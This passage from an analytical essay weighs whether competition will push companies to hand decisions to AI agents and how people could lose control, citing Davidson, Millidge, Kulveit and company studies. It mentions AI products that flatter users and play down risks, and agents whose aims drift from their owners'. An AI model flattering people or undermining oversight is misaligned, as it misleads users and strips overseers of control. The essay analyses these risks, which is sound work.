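Some of the best available evidence is about using agents rather than leaving them to work alone. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company wrote more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. In a comparison described in the Korean summary, 192 engineers who had adopted agents added much more code than 74 who had not. The company deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people.

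The engineers did not adopt agents at random, and those who started early may have had more suitable work. More code doesn't necessarily mean more profit. Above all, people were still directing and checking these agents, so the results are much stronger evidence for buying agents than for dismissing the people who review their work.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. This gives some support to the argument that competition pushes companies to hand more control to AI, because a company that only adds a chatbot to its existing jobs may gain little. But Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and reorganizing a job around an agent can mean giving someone more time to supervise it.

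Where agents have had the most authority, their results have been poor or hard to check. Andon Market was losing money five months after it opened, a simple program beat every AI model in the simulated software company, and Skyfall's growth figures come from the company itself. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (January 2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory said Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which made human oversight more valuable for those tasks.

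Such evidence goes out of date quickly. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the exact level is uncertain, but an improvement that large would be hard to dismiss.

A large company could run the missing test itself. If it had 400 shops, it could require managers to approve the agent's actions in 200 chosen at random, let the agents in the others act alone, and compare profits, complaints and serious errors after a year. The test would provide little evidence about rare disasters, but it would show whether ordinary oversight costs as much as its critics assume.

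### Agents that work for the owners

Even if competition forces companies to hand decisions to agents, the people at the top may keep their power. Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he describes as very rough. He accepts that most people could lose influence as their work loses its value, but he thinks those who own companies or govern states would keep theirs unless AI is misaligned. He therefore thinks the more likely result is a great concentration of power among a few people.

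Davidson sees no reason why competition would require AI systems to own anything. An owner could compete by telling agents to make as much money as possible and never checking on them, and would still collect the profits. On this view, the sixfold advantage of the company without review goes to its shareholders, who have given up daily decisions, as most shareholders did long ago.

He also expects truthful AI advisers to warn powerful people before they lose control. A chief executive could ask whether a planned change would leave her unable to dismiss her agents five years later, and reject the change if so. The process would be gradual, so people would have time to see problems and respond, with much better AI to help them than they have today.

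Davidson challenges keeping people in charge most directly by arguing that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control. People are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. Suppose that 60 percent of the time, a chief executive picks the option she would want if she had full information, while an agent that shares her aims picks it 85 percent of the time. She gets what she wants more often by letting the agent decide.

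A little evidence suggests that agents can improve on people's choices. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course, showed models only the earlier work, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which knew how each session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall.

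Much of the disagreement is about what control means. An executive who cares only about results has more control with the better agent, but one who also wants to be able to change course may have less, because she could lose the knowledge and staff she would need if the agent's aims turned out to differ from hers. Davidson's case assumes that the agent shares her aims, and Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much she could lose if it doesn't.

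Truthful advice may also be harder to get than he first suggests, as he acknowledges when he tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines hundreds of companies selling AI products that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Some people want truthful systems and can buy them, but others deny that those systems are any more honest. This is plausible because participants in the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering advice more.

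A truthful AI adviser doesn't remove the competition either, so a chief executive could fully understand her position and still have no good option. The adviser might tell her that she will lose control within five years if she drops review, but that keeping it will bankrupt the company within two.

### Owning a company that AI runs

Some researchers expect shareholders to have their own AI agents. A shareholder's agent could read every report, question the company's agents and vote in the shareholder's interest. Shareholder control has long been weakened by the fact that someone with a few hundred shares has no reason to spend a week studying a company, and such an agent would help with this. It would work only if the shareholder's agent got information that the company's agents had not selected, and if the shareholder could tell whether the agent was loyal.

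Critics of this view imagine two competing companies. The owners of the first tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The owners of the second ask for the same, provided that people stay in charge. If that condition puts the second company at any disadvantage, the first should win, and its owners may no longer control it. But Davidson's reasoning suggests that a loyal AI would serve the first company's owners without a separate instruction to keep them in charge. The result therefore depends on whether an AI that pursues a company's growth is also loyal to the company's owners.

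A company's aims can differ from those of the people who own and run it. Companies already shape the people who lead them, and a chief executive may pursue growth that her shareholders, or even she, would not have chosen. An agent trained to serve "the company" could pursue such growth more persistently.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that people may lose control even if they own the capital, because owners who no longer understand how their wealth works rely on the AI systems that manage it, and those systems make the decisions that determine who gains over time. He compared these owners to landed aristocrats, who held most of the wealth when industry began to grow but lost their position to the people who built and ran it.

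An owner can lose influence this way without becoming poorer. Suppose people who leave their money in safe investments own half of an economy's capital, and their half grows by 5 percent a year while the other half grows by 20 percent. After ten years they are more than 60 percent richer but own only about a fifth of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and note that general prosperity could hide it.

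Davidson replies that people would own the faster-growing capital too, since AI systems own nothing by default and governments could tax them if they did. Millidge's argument is stronger about control than about legal ownership. A shareholder can remain the legal owner for decades while relying on agents to report what the property is worth, how it is doing and whether to replace those agents.

Even if Davidson is entirely right, his argument is only partly reassuring for executives. It applies to people who own capital or hold the highest positions, and most executives are employees. Loyal AI representatives would help shareholders learn more about a company, but those shareholders would still have a good reason to replace the chief executive if an agent ran the company more profitably.

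### Opposition and agreement

The competition argument also leaves out people who resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but none that slows it. In their scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. The critique borrows the idea that technology creates options, but people decide whether to use them.

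A single furniture maker that refuses to hand control to AI may lose its customers to competitors that did. Opposition therefore has to affect many companies at once, through unions, consumer campaigns or laws. Commonwealth Bank gave 45 employees their jobs back after their union challenged its figures, and several American states have considered banning AI from formal management positions. These cases show that opposition sometimes works, but not that it would be strong enough when a whole industry could save most of its labor costs.

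Davidson expects the most powerful people to reach agreements, because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two furniture makers each earn $10 million a year while both keep human review. If only one drops it, that company earns $14 million and the other earns $3 million. If both drop it, errors and lower prices leave each with $8 million. The first company to drop review gains $4 million in the first year, but if its rival follows a year later, it then earns $2 million a year less than before. Those losses cancel the gain by the end of the third year, so a company that expects to stay in business longer than that does better to keep review.

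An agreement to slow down works only if each company can see what the others are doing. Companies' public documents reveal little about how much they have delegated, and a company could drop most of its human review without anyone outside noticing. Such an agreement is also harder to reach among 500 furniture makers than between two, and it could break competition law. Ordinary companies would probably need a government to set the rule and inspect them.

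AI laboratories are closer to Davidson's case because only a few lead the field. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI. Yet when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic pointed to its own safeguards. Each company can sincerely want an agreement to slow down and still see no need to stop alone.

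### What the heads of AI companies want

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, thinks companies should go much further with AI. He tells chief executives in *Why Kai-Fu Lee thinks companies need an AI boss* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) that they face a "Darwinian choice" if they want more than "AI theater." In *Why Almost Every Corporate AI Transformation Fails*, Lee (2026) argues that companies use their most capable technology on their least important problems.

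If Lee is right about those failures, the pressure to delegate strategy can't yet be very strong, because nearly all companies are surviving without having done so successfully. He expects this to change, but he runs 01.AI, a Chinese AI company, and gains if executives believe him.

His own use of AI is more modest than the phrase "AI boss" suggests. Huxiu's *21世纪CEO会否被AI取代？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI chief executives, describes an internal system called "Kaifu AI," which summarizes meetings he did not attend, and a "commitment ledger," which tracks whether managers have kept their promises. Both tools give a human chief executive more control over his managers.

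Huxiu reports that other technology leaders disagree about how much of running a company AI could take over. OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks AI could do the central work of management within a few years, and would like an AI successor. Google's Sundar Pichai has suggested that a chief executive's job may be among the easier ones for AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella regards AI as a tool that people must direct, and finds the idea of a company run entirely by AI far-fetched. All three men's companies sell AI to other businesses, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain their differences.

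The disagreement became public in November 2026. Axios reported on the 25th that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, publicly supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

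Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. The companies compete for customers, staff and political support, so each gains by presenting itself as the one that will keep people in control.

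Altman's support for human control is compatible with his wish for an AI successor if people still choose the successor and can remove it. Amodei made a similar distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Company strategy doesn't fall clearly into either category. An agent could plan a factory closure as one more task, but the closure could also decide the future of the surrounding town.
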